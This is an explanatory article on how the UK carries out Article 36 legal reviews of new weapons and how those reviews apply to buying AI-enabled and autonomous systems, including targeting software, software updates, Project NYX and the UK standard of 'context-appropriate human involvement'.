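# UK legal reviews of new weapons and the purchase of autonomous systems

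## What Article 36 requires and how the UK carries out a review

A weapon review is a legal check that a state makes on a new weapon before its forces use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires these reviews. It also covers any new "means or method of warfare", meaning the equipment that serves weapons and the ways forces use them. In the United Kingdom, serving military lawyers carry out the reviews for the Ministry of Defence. They mainly apply international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which governs conduct in war.

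Purchases of autonomous systems have drawn attention to these reviews. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action, so much depends on what people learned about it beforehand. In June 2025 the government announced more than £4 billion for autonomous systems, and it is putting more than £1 billion into the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons through shared data and AI. Sari and Evans (2026) give both figures in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. They also point out that few rules of international humanitarian law bear directly on the design and development of weapons, and Article 36 is one of those rules.

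### The duty, phrase by phrase

Article 36 applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit the use of that weapon "in some or all circumstances". The UK ratified the Protocol on 28 January 1998, according to the UK Government's first *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level* (2019). *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) records that the UK set up a formal review system at that time. On ratifying, the UK also entered a reservation for nuclear weapons, which therefore fall outside the reviews.

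"Study, development, acquisition or adoption" covers everything from early research to entry into service, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, explains in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006). A weapon bought off the shelf needs a review just as much as one built to the military's own specification. But the duty falls on states. Sari and Evans note that a company developing an armed drone with its own money does not have to carry out a review, although government funding for the work may trigger the duty. They also stress that Article 36 concerns use and not possession. A state could review a weapon, find it unlawful in every circumstance and keep it without breaching the article, although an arms-control treaty might still forbid possession.

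In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, McClelland (2003) interprets "new" as new to the state in question. He wrote the paper in a personal capacity while he was the Army lawyer who reviewed all land equipment for the British forces. A rifle that has been in service abroad for twenty years is still new to a country that buys it. Weapons already in service when a state ratified the Protocol are not new, though McClelland thought it prudent to review any that had become controversial. An upgraded weapon counts as new if the upgrade changes what it can do, but not if it only makes the weapon lighter to carry. The ICRC would also include old weapons whose legality may have changed because the state has joined another treaty.

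The Protocol does not define means or methods of warfare, so it is harder to say what counts as one. McClelland's test is whether an item directly affects a force's offensive capability. A mine-clearance vehicle does, so it needs a review even though it harms no one. He would also review a communications system that analyses target data and produces a targeting solution, because it is part of the decision to attack, but not one that only passes data along or plots the positions of units on a map. For the ICRC, methods include the ways in which doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) direct the use of a weapon. McClelland excludes tactics and rules of engagement, arguing that commanders write them for particular operations and no reviewer can anticipate them.

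Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". A few weapons, such as poison, are always unlawful. Most are lawful in some settings and unlawful in others, and a review has to consider both kinds of prohibition. The ICRC limits the review to a weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon and no state has to foresee every way of doing so. The result therefore depends on how forces plan to use the weapon. A munition with a very wide destructive radius may be lawful to use in open country but nearly impossible to use lawfully against a target in a town. In such cases, the ICRC wants the reviewer to attach conditions to the approval, which then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures.

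Article 36 prescribes no procedure. In its commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC infers only that a state must have some internal procedure and that other parties may ask about it. Practice varies a lot. Among the nine countries that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed, the Netherlands has a working group that investigates, a commission that advises and a defence minister whose decision binds the armed forces. Belgium has a six-member commission whose advice is not binding, though the forces usually follow it. British reviews take the form of written legal advice. According to McClelland, reviewers in some countries hold an effective veto. The published British guidance does not mention a veto or explain what happens if reviewers advise that a weapon would be unlawful.

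Article 36 also does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders have little to check. According to the ICRC's commentary, which McClelland quotes, a state need not announce its finding even if it concludes that a new weapon is prohibited.

### The legal questions a review asks

The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or a rule of customary law (general practice that states accept as binding) prohibits or restricts this kind of weapon. The UK Government's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level* (second edition, 2024) includes biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers among the weapons prohibited for the UK. Other rules restrict weapons, such as incendiaries, without banning them. None of these treaties bans autonomous weapon systems as a class, so a review of one will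 usually depend on the general rules that apply to every weapon.

One of those rules, in Article 35(2) of the Protocol, forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". It protects combatants as well as civilians. Under the UK's manual on the law of armed conflict, applying the rule means weighing a weapon's effects in battle against the military task it has to perform. In 1997 an ICRC project proposed medical thresholds to make the test more objective. A weapon would fail if, for example, more than 25% of its casualties died in the field or more than 5% in hospital. Government experts who met in Switzerland in 2001 objected, and McClelland agreed with their main legal point, that injury figures alone cannot show that suffering was unnecessary because that also depends on what the military purpose required.

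The rules that protect civilians need defining with some care, because the whole debate about autonomy draws on them:

- **Distinction** obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at military objectives.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the incidental harm that the attacker should expect to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
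- **Precautions** are the practical steps an attacker must take: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and giving effective warning where circumstances permit.

These duties fall on the people who plan and carry out a particular attack, and nobody can discharge them in advance from a test report. So a review asks something narrower. Can forces direct this weapon at a specific military objective, and can they limit its effects as the Protocol requires? If the answer to either is no, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and Article 51(4) rules it out. Reviewers judge accuracy by the type of weapon, since nobody expects of an artillery shell what they expect of a sniper's rifle. As early as 2003 McClelland applied this test to weapons that identify and attack targets with no "man in the loop". He thought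 they could pass. Combined sensors might tell military from civilian objects well enough, an operator might watch remotely and switch the weapon off, or orders might confine it to areas clear of civilians. (He was writing before machine learning complicated the question.)

A separate rule, in Articles 35(3) and 55, prohibits weapons that a state intends or should expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The bar is high because the damage must meet all three conditions. McClelland measured "long-term" in years rather than months and expected toxic components to be the main practical concern.

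If no existing rule covers a weapon, the ICRC says the reviewer should still ask whether it offends the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a fallback known as the Martens clause. British reviewers also consider any applicable human rights law, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, and under the UK's manual they take account of how international humanitarian law is likely to develop. Belgian reviewers do not consider likely changes in the law. The British approach has an obvious financial motive, since a weapon may take decades to pass from concept to disposal and a ministry does not want to buy one that a treaty is about to outlaw.

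### A British review from start to finish

The main official account of the process is the Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, a short guidance document from March 2016. At that time the reviewing lawyers worked at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), the ministry's think tank and doctrine-writing body at Shrivenham. The legal branch had one lawyer each from the Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force, all qualified barristers or solicitors with current practising certificates and some operational experience. They normally served for three years, and the senior post rotated among the services. The ministry stressed that DCDC was outside any single service's chain of command. DCDC was still part of the ministry, however, and the lawyers wrote their reviews on behalf of the ministry's central legal staff.

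DCDC assigns one lawyer to follow a new technology's development and then lead the review. The lawyer's conclusions depend on what the project team hands over, so the guidance requires the team to disclose all relevant documents as soon as they exist, including the results of tests, trials, live firings and computer modelling. The lawyer lists this material in the footnotes of the advice so that later readers can see which facts support each conclusion. According to McClelland, simulated battles show how much military advantage the equipment brings, which matters for the test of unnecessary suffering, and the "concept of use", the declared plan for employing the weapon, shows what safeguards surround it. He adds that medical research may exist because the developers wanted to protect their own troops from the weapon's effects. He is wary of manufacturers' brochures, which emphasise a weapon's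 strengths and sometimes describe it as "legal", because the state has to establish that for itself. The ministry can run independent tests to verify what a manufacturer supplies, as Boulanin and Verbruggen note, and the lawyers can consult doctors, government scientists, engineers and environmental specialists.

Formal advice arrives at three points in a purchase:

- **Initial Gate**, when the ministry decides to commit funds to developing a capability.
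- **Main Gate**, when it commits fully to buying a particular piece of equipment.
- **Entry into service**, when the finished equipment reaches the forces.

In its 2024 account, the government lists the same three points but calls the first two the Outline Business Case and the Full Business Case. The reviews are deliberately timed to coincide with key procurement decisions. Military need and commercial prudence drive procurement, and McClelland warns that officials may not properly consider legal advice that comes at other times. The UK Ministry of Defence says reviewing lawyers and procurement teams are in constant contact between the formal points, partly so that legal concerns can be raised early enough to avoid wasting money. Any later change in a system's use or capability leads to another review.

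The lead reviewer sends a draft to the procurement team, mainly so that the team can confirm that the lawyer has understood the technology correctly and completely. Other lawyers in the branch review the legal analysis. This had been an informal practice, but by 2016 the branch had recently begun to require a second reviewer, as well as the lead, to approve and sign every piece of advice.

The signed advice may record limits on how forces can use the weapon. The guidance gives no examples of such limits and does not indicate how often the advice includes them. For comparison, the Dutch authorities told Boulanin and Verbruggen that they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions or restrictions.

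When events on a battlefield create a sudden need, the ministry may buy or modify a weapon much faster than the normal process allows. The lawyers can then give their review orally and provide full written advice later. The 2016 text sets no deadline for the oral review. The UK Government set one in 2024, stating that the project must obtain a review before the equipment enters service, but it did not say how soon the written advice must follow.

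Some equipment needs no review, in which case the lawyers record a decision that it lies outside Article 36, which the ministry calls a "non-review". The guidance gives a new tactical radio or navigation equipment as likely examples, but sighting equipment, laser designators, data links and software that processes target data all require review. Even when the lawyers decide against reviewing an item, they consider whether it changes the performance of the ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries it enough to require a fresh review of the whole. Weapons that their makers call non-lethal still need review, as the defence minister Adam Ingram told the Commons (Hansard, 2003). As of 2019, the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed cyber tools separately, but the government's 2024 account no longer mentions that arrangement.

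### Why an ally's review is not enough

Much of what the UK buys is already in service elsewhere, often with a close ally that has reviewed it, but the UK still carries out its own review. The UK Ministry of Defence says this is because states have different legal obligations and interpret even shared obligations differently. The United States, for example, has different obligations from the UK. It has reviewed its weapons since 1974 but is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that its policy treated cluster munitions as legitimate weapons with distinct advantages. The UK had ratified a treaty banning them in 2010 and had destroyed the last of its stock by the end of 2013. A US review could therefore have correctly approved a cluster munition that the treaty barred the UK from buying.

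The reviewing lawyers keep in touch with their counterparts abroad, in some cases through exchange posts. In 2015 DCDC held what the ministry called the first international forum on weapon reviews, where fourteen states compared their methods. It organised a second in 2016.

### Where the reviewing lawyers work now

In September 2022 the government still said that the reviews took place at DCDC, in a ministerial answer on autonomous weapons reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). DCDC became Defence Futures after a reorganisation in July 2024. Its legal team continued to review new weapons and also maintained the manual on the law of armed conflict, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* page. Defence Futures has since closed. Its successor is part of the new Military Strategic Headquarters, and the ministry's page for it, *Defence Futures and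 Force Design (F&FD)*, lists teams for foresight, analysis and concepts but no lawyers. The doctrine writers now have a separate page, *Joint Doctrine*, which does not mention weapon reviews either.

The lawyers have continued their work. *Written evidence from Professor Aurel Sari (DEF0002)*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry on 22 June 2026, attributes the reviews to the legal branch of "what was, until recently, Defence Futures". Neither Sari nor the ministry's pages state which organisation the branch now belongs to. It probably moved with the rest of Defence Futures, but that is a guess.

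Neither body still exists, but the 2016 guidance was still the published version at the end of May 2026, and the ministry's page for *UK weapon reviews* (2016) showed no update since 11 March 2016. Suppliers who consult it will find an organisation that no longer exists and two procurement gates that the government has since renamed. The steps may well be unchanged, since the government still cited the document in 2024 to explain how it gives effect to Article 36. Sari reports that the ministry is revising the manual and that the new edition should cover military uses of AI.

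## How reviews apply to AI-enabled and autonomous systems being bought

Software complicates every stage of a weapon review. Lawyers may disagree about whether a program needs a review. A company may finish its product before the ministry sees it, and an update can change the product after the lawyers have signed their advice.

### Which software needs a review

The 2016 rule on software that processes target data, read literally, covers most AI decision-support systems used in targeting. These systems find, rank or propose targets or courses of action for a person to decide on. But Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that AI decision-support systems and various cloud services can fall outside Article 36, even though they may raise serious legal concerns. He does not explain how that fits with the ministry's list.

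Sari sets out his reasoning in an article with Evans, using a fictional case from a set of teaching cards that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, helped to produce. An AI system recommends a strike to a commander, but its analysis of civilian movements is flawed and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. Sari and Evans argue that the system is not a means of attack, because no weapon needs it to work. They argue that it is not a method either, because the commander still decides, and the software no more determines how forces deliver the attack than a set of briefing slides does. If the system instead nominated targets and other units attacked them with no decision in between, automated selection would be a distinct way of fighting, and so a method.

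Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, comes to a different conclusion. McClelland's test is whether equipment directly affects a force's offensive capability, and Buchan applies it to three systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, Gospel does the same for buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Buchan considers all three to be means of warfare, although people make the final targeting decisions. He would exclude from that category software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate.

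Published British practice is closer to Buchan. Sari and Evans offer a defensible reading of terms that the treaty leaves undefined, but the ministry's list is longer than their reading requires. (If they are right about the treaty, the ministry could shorten the list without breaching it.)

The difference matters for the Digital Targeting Web because the web is a network of many parts and not a single product. The government's Defence Investment Plan of summer 2026 allots it £1.8 billion, according to the campaign group Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The army's Project ASGARD is part of the web. Sari and Evans report that British forces are using ASGARD to test drones, fire-control software and on-board AI from Helsing, a company founded in 2021. For the parts of a network like this, the three readings would probably give the following results:

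| Part of the network | UK Ministry of Defence (2016 list) | Sari and Evans | Buchan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike drone | Review | Review | Review |
| Fire-control software | Review | Review, if the weapon needs it to work | Review |
| Data link carrying target data | Review | Review, if the weapon needs it to work | Review, if it is critical to an attack |
| Software that ranks targets for a commander | Review | No review | Review |
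| General cloud service | Not listed | May need none | Review only if it informs targeting |

Most of what British forces are known to have tested under ASGARD would therefore need a review under any of these readings. The dispute is over target-ranking software, whose status, in Sari and Evans's view, depends on how a unit sets it up. If the unit removes the step where an officer approves each target, the software becomes a method of warfare, and an earlier decision not to review it no longer holds.

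Lawyers who review the parts one at a time could also miss what the connected system does. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. A targeting web with no human decision between sensor and weapon would presumably count as one system too. The rule that a new component can trigger a fresh review of the equipment around it partly addresses this problem. Under the 2016 guidance, novel uses of existing equipment may also need a review.

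Even where software needs no review, the people who use it must obey the law. In the teaching-card case, Sari and Evans conclude that the commander almost certainly broke the duty to take precautions. They say that launching a strike on the system's recommendation without good grounds for trusting it is like flipping a coin.

### Systems that firms build before the ministry asks

The formal review points suit what Sari calls requirements-led buying. Under this approach, the ministry identifies a gap in its capabilities, writes a specification, invites bids and checks progress in stages. The lawyers can advise before anything is built. Organisations within the National Armaments Director Group manage most of these programmes. The group now includes Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), which buys equipment for the ministry.

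A growing share of military AI is developed through another route, which Sari calls innovation-led. Companies raise private money, build a product and then look for a government customer. Helsing developed a strike drone and a decision-support platform with venture capital. The American firm Anduril advertises that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". The government has accepted that the traditional model, designed for hardware, does not suit the AI sector well.

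Procurement reform has moved the ministry towards such firms. The Integrated Procurement Model, which the previous government announced in February 2024, favours "spiral" development, in which forces take an early version of a system and improve it in steps. UK Defence Innovation, launched in July 2025 with £400 million a year, is meant to make it simpler for companies to enter defence work. Sari mentions a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce only as one of several bodies with which the reviewing lawyers still need close links.

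None of this alters the duty to review, and the three review points were still in place in 2024. But a finished product has already passed the first of them, the decision to pay for development. According to Buchan, the duty begins when a state considers buying a weapon, because that counts as studying it. He thinks a review can be light while a weapon is an idea, must become more intensive during development, and can be light again at entry into service if the earlier work was sound. With an off-the-shelf product, the intensive review has to happen around the decision to buy.

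By then, according to Sari and Evans, the remaining options are a costly redesign, restrictions that remove much of the weapon's value, or abandonment, all worse than those available earlier. They expect pressure for lenient readings of the law to grow with the cost of these options and the urgency of the military need. This prediction is plausible, but they give no British example. The ministry can always refuse a product that a company built at its own risk, but refusal is harder when troops need the product and no alternative exists.

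Before a formal review begins, the reviewing lawyers try to advise defence teams, and the Army Artificial Intelligence Centre includes legal advisers in its checks on AI. But Sari and Evans describe the reviewing branch as already stretched, with no mandate to deal with start-ups new to defence, which are also the firms least likely to employ a lawyer who knows this field.

Those firms can consult the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive also intended to guide industry. It requires AI projects to comply with national and international law and with five principles. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) lists these as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The understanding principle, for example, requires a team to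 identify everyone who interacts with a system and work out how well each group needs to understand it. *The UK's AI Principles*, a discussion tool made with Dstl, adds that projects with significant legal or ethical risks must go to senior oversight bodies or ministers.

JSP 936 contains very little law. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on legal matters in the section that covers both, and they find nothing about law in the passages on assurance, the process of gathering evidence that a system works as it should. One paragraph tells developers to get their own advice on the legal framework that applies to their product. Sari objects that a company cannot decide what the UK's treaty obligations require. The ethical text can also be hard to reconcile with the law. It asks teams to make the effects of AI on people, including those whom forces target, "as positive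 as possible", and Sari and Evans wonder whether killing a lawful target with AI's help now needs a separate ethical justification. An accompanying handbook has templates and checklists for suppliers, but its legal section was still unpublished when Sari and Evans wrote.

### Reviewing a weapon that selects its own targets

Commanders normally apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, because they know the battlefield and reviewers do not. Buchan accepts this division of labour. It works less well for a weapon that selects targets, because the weapon does so after the commander's last action and relies on software the commander cannot inspect. Someone has to establish beforehand where that software is reliable, and it is the reviewing lawyers who have the test results.

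Buchan wants reviewers to attach conditions whenever a weapon makes these rules harder to follow, while leaving the commander's judgement to the commander. His example is an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The review would give commanders a checklist of those conditions. For AI that experts cannot adequately explain or predict, he suggests stricter limits, such as defensive use only or direct human control at all times. If those fail, he writes, the reviewer may have to conclude that forces cannot lawfully use the weapon. In Britain, the results of a review go into the system's usage instructions and authorities, according to a ministerial answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament.

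The law gives no figure for how accurate a weapon must be. Sari and Evans point out that nobody has agreed whether a "high" level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. A reviewer can learn little from a test score without combining it with facts about the place where forces will use the weapon.

Suppose the ministry is considering a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and then dives onto a target. A company already sells it with target-recognition software, which in tests flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. In an area with 100 military vehicles and 1,900 civilian ones, the software would flag 95 of each, so half of the vehicles it flags would be civilian. In an area with 1,000 of each, the same software would flag 950 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, so only 5% of the vehicles it flags would be civilian.

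If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, the civilian share of flagged vehicles is

0.05(1 − *p*) ÷ [0.05(1 − *p*) + 0.95*p*].

That share would fall to 1% only if about 84% of all the vehicles in the area were military. Where only 1 in 20 is military, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.26% to bring the share down to 5%.

In the area with heavy civilian traffic, a munition that attacked whatever it flagged would be as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a military one. Forces could hardly claim to be directing it at a specific military objective, so that use would probably be indiscriminate. They also could not weigh the civilian vehicles as incidental harm under the proportionality rule, because those vehicles would be the objects of the attack. Even the 5% result does not guarantee that an attack would be lawful. The attacker must still do everything feasible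 to verify each target, and the test scores do not show whether a bus is parked beside a correctly identified tank.

A review that approved the munition might record limits like these:

- The munition may attack without an operator's confirmation only where recent surveillance has found almost no civilian vehicles.
- Elsewhere, an operator must confirm each target from live images, and the munition must abandon the attack if the link fails.
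- The operator must set a boundary and a time limit for each flight, since traffic can change within the hour.
- Forces may use it only against the vehicle types, and in the terrain, light and weather, that the tests covered.
- The approval applies only to the software version that the ministry tested.

### Updates, retraining and learning in use

Suppose the company sends an update six months after the purchase. The new software flags 98% of military vehicles and 8% of civilian ones. It misses fewer targets, so the company can fairly advertise an improvement. But in the area where 1 vehicle in 20 is military, the civilian share of flagged vehicles rises from 50% to about 61%.

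Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, whereas the ministry requires one after any change in use or capability. For example, he says software that defends a military's own network needs a new review if someone modifies it to attack the enemy's network, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He also rejects the view of some states and scholars that AI-enabled weapons need continuous review. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their time in service.

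His test is sensible for hardware but harder to apply to retrained software. An engineer can see that a drone is lighter, but retraining can alter how a program classifies objects in ways that its own developers cannot fully explain. Often nobody will know whether the change is material until someone has repeated the tests. A workable rule would therefore put every retrained version through the tests behind the original review, and lawyers would review it again if error rates had risen for any kind of target or setting. New target types, new sensors and the removal of a human approval stage should trigger a review without waiting for test results. So should a change in the UK's legal obligations, as Buchan argues.

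A finished review can also go out of date even if the software does not change. Forces may take the weapon to a country where civilians drive different vehicles, which the guidance would cover as a change in use. An enemy may learn to fool the sensors. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. Sari and Evans argue that because operators can foresee such failures, the law requires them to keep monitoring performance. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook that accompanies JSP 936 provides for continued monitoring. But the directive contains so little law that it is unclear how a bad result would reach the reviewing lawyers.

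A weapon that learns during operations is harder still to review, because after a week of use it may no longer be the version the lawyers approved. Buchan doubts that even thorough testing can establish how such a system will behave. Reviewers could forbid the weapon to learn while deployed, but allow engineers to collect the data, retrain the software at home and submit the result as a new version. This would give up some of the speed that makes learning attractive, but the lawyers would have a fixed product to assess.

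### Project NYX

The army wants armed drones to fly with its Apache attack helicopters, and Project NYX is the demonstrator for them. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) is the contracting authority, and UK Defence Innovation is running the project. The original DE&S notice to industry, *Land Autonomous Collaborative Platform* (2025), put the project's value at £83 million before tax and listed strike among the drones' tasks. The drones are to be "commanded not controlled", meaning a crew assigns them tasks but does not steer them.

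Seven firms reached an early stage of NYX, which the Ministry of Defence's *Futuristic helicopter drones programme advances as British based companies selected* described as shaping "the future of autonomous weapons systems". Four remained when the ministry awarded £10 million for designs in 2026: Anduril, BAE Systems, Tekever and Thales. It planned to choose up to two that autumn to build prototypes, and aimed to field a version by 2030. The ministry's announcement of the four, *British-based firms lead the way for Apache helicopter support drones*, promised both that the drones would be "fully autonomous" and that a human would make every decision that results in the use of weapons. The two statements are compatible if the autonomy covers flying and searching but not firing. In that case NYX would not be an autonomous weapon system, though it would still need a review as a new weapon that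 finds targets.

Ministers have stressed that NYX is only a demonstrator. Decisions on buying the drones will follow the trials, according to UK Defence Journal's *No decision yet on how many drones to fly with Apache*. That does not postpone the legal duty, and the lawyers should have given their first advice when the ministry committed money to development. There appears to be no public record of whether they did. The notice to industry and the announcement of the four firms contain nothing about a weapon review.

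Under the notice, suppliers may have to define "operational design domains", the conditions in which an autonomous system should work, and propose ways of governing repeated changes to its software. Lawyers reviewing the system could use a well-defined domain as a basis for limits on its use, and good control of software versions would help them know when to review it again.

### The 2026 regulatory review and Sari's remedies

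In February 2026 the ministry began a review of the rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems, aiming to make regulation as simple and permissive as possible. It concentrates on safety and operational rules, from development and testing to deployment, and leaves out procurement rules, which other reviews are examining. The Ministry of Defence's call for submissions, *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), does not mention Article 36, but it invites examples of any other process that adds time or cost, so a company could complain about weapon reviews. The government could respond by making them faster or better staffed, but domestic reform cannot remove the treaty duty to carry them out. In July the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that "sandbox" measures in a Bill then before it would help with testing, as UK Defence Journal's *UK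 reviewing rules that slow drone testing MPs told* reported. Such measures typically relax rules for supervised trials.

Sari wants the ministry to work out what the law requires for particular uses of AI and turn the answers into performance standards, including how much human involvement each use needs. He wants industry to receive those standards early enough to influence design. He would also give the reviewing lawyers the staff and mandate to advise companies, especially start-ups. He does not ask for new regulation. Under his proposals, the company making the invented munition might know the acceptable rate of false alarms before it trained the software. But that rate depends on where forces use the weapon, so a useful standard would have to specify the conditions of use as well as the required performance.

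Some of this work has begun. Sari says the ministry is revising its manual on the law of armed conflict and preparing a new edition of JSP 936 that may contain more legal guidance. In April 2026, two months before Sari's submission, Pollard gave the ministry's general position in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). He said that defence applies "rigorous commercial procurement, assurance, and governance processes" to AI, in accordance with its legal obligations and published ethical principles. The answer does not specify how well a start-up's target-recognition software has to perform.

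## What "context-appropriate human involvement" means

Since 2022 the UK has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People must exercise judgement over such a weapon, but what kind of judgement they exercise, and when, can vary with how forces use it. The phrase comes from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a Ministry of Defence policy statement that accompanies the Defence AI Strategy.

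The policy allows two forms of involvement. One is "some form of real-time human supervision", such as a sailor who watches a screen and can switch the system off. The other is control that people exercise in advance by setting the system's operational parameters, which might include where it can fly, for how long and what it can attack. In principle, an officer could set these limits, launch the weapon and have no further contact with it. The ministry warned that always insisting on live supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" on performance. It also wrote that a more autonomous system is not necessarily more capable, and that it would decide the right degree of autonomy case by case.

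In an annex on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the ministry says that a weapon that selects and attacks targets without context-appropriate human involvement is unacceptable, and that it believes using one could not satisfy international humanitarian law. It also states that the UK has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop them.

### The loop, meaningful control and the legal test

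People often describe human control by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds, chooses and attacks a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only after someone approves. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. One weapon may allow all three, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a description of a system whose operator can choose among them. The UK standard does not require any particular arrangement. A weapon confined in advance to a certain area and type of target can meet the standard with the human out of the loop.

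Context-appropriate human involvement is supposed to produce "meaningful human control". The UK government made this link in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), its reply to a committee on AI in weapon systems. The distinction is useful because a person can be involved without controlling anything, as when an officer approves a target with no time to check it.

The UK Government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, also from 2024, treats control as meaningful if it is enough to satisfy the UK's policies, its ethical principles and its obligations under international humanitarian law. This is partly circular, since the policy in question is the one that calls for appropriate involvement, and only the legal obligations provide an independent test.

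*JSP 936 Part 1*, the UK Ministry of Defence's internal directive on dependable AI, repeats the formula and adds an expectation that developers could modify any system, whatever its concept, to achieve meaningful human control. In 2022 the ministry was less confident, writing that some concepts might prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly.

A weapon review instead tests whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use. A chemical shell is illegal even when a soldier aims and fires it by hand. The ministry promised in 2022 to decide on the necessary human involvement "similarly systematically", which suggests a process alongside the review. The two tests overlap, because a weapon that nobody adequately controls will probably also fail to meet the rules on distinction. However, ministers can change the policy on human involvement at any time, but not the treaty.

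### Controls before, during and after use

The government does not look for human involvement only at the moment of attack. It counts every point in a system's life at which "authorised, suitably qualified and experienced people" use their judgement to influence, direct or limit what the system does. In its reply to the Lords it grouped the controls by time:

- **Before use:** policy, risk management, testing and operator training.
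- **During use:** the targeting process, the limits that people set on the system, monitoring of its performance, and coordination with other forces in the area.
- **After use:** reports on the action, investigations and updates to the system.

Weapon reviews are one of these controls. The government told the Lords that the reviews are not simple "review and release" events, and that an update that materially changed a weapon would call for another review. This position is closer to Buchan's threshold than to the ministry's 2016 guidance.

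There is a good argument for considering human involvement over the whole life of a system, because a person who approves a strike in two seconds may contribute less to its legality than the engineer who found, a year earlier, that the sensor confuses buses with trucks. The Lords committee wanted operators to have enough technical knowledge and confidence to override a system. The government agreed, adding only that operators would not need an engineer's knowledge.

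The approach also has a weakness. If the decisions of designers, testers and whoever orders a weapon's use all count as human involvement, then every weapon has it. The government addresses part of this problem in its submission to the UN, where it insists that the life-cycle approach does not shift accountability from commanders to developers, and that developers must build systems whose users can rely on them. This settles who is accountable for an attack, but leaves open whether good testing can make up for having no one watching when the weapon strikes.

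### Why the definition matters so much

Whether the UK has fully autonomous weapons depends on the definition, and British officials have used more than one. Ministry doctrine from the 2010s, since withdrawn, defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent" and choose its own course of action to achieve it. Hardly any machine of that period could do this, so it was easy to say that the UK had no such weapons. Doctrine that Watts quoted to the Lords committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* classed Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, as merely "automated". The old definition would exclude fewer systems today. The drones in Project NYX, which are meant to take a task from a helicopter crew and work out how to do it, come closer to meeting it.

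In December 2023 the Lords committee proposed a lower threshold. A weapon would be *fully* autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. It would be *partially* autonomous if it had some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identifying or engaging a target. The committee thought the lack of a working definition made it harder for the UK to form policy and take a full part in international talks. It saw no good reason why the UK could not adopt a flexible definition, as other states had.

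The government refused in February 2024, mainly for an openly political reason. Campaigners and some states tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and the government saw this as a threat to British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It feared that adversaries would use such a treaty to restrain others and ignore it themselves. It also argued that international humanitarian law already prohibits the outcomes that worried the committee.

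Its technical objection was that the proposed definition is based on what a weapon can do, regardless of the controls around it. A system with an autonomous mode that its owners had permanently disabled might still fall within a ban. This criticism of the wording is fair, but a drafter could meet it by defining how forces use a weapon instead of the weapon itself. The fear of a ban is a reason not to publish any definition, however good.

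Later in 2024 the government told the UN what it meant by "fully autonomous": weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The second half of this excludes very little, because the same submission maintains that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, however autonomous it is. The first half therefore does nearly all the work. The results differ a good deal from the other two definitions:

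| System | Ministry doctrine of the 2010s | Lords committee | UK Government, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Not autonomous | Fully autonomous, if shooting down a missile counts as lethal force | Not fully autonomous if the crew sets suitable limits |
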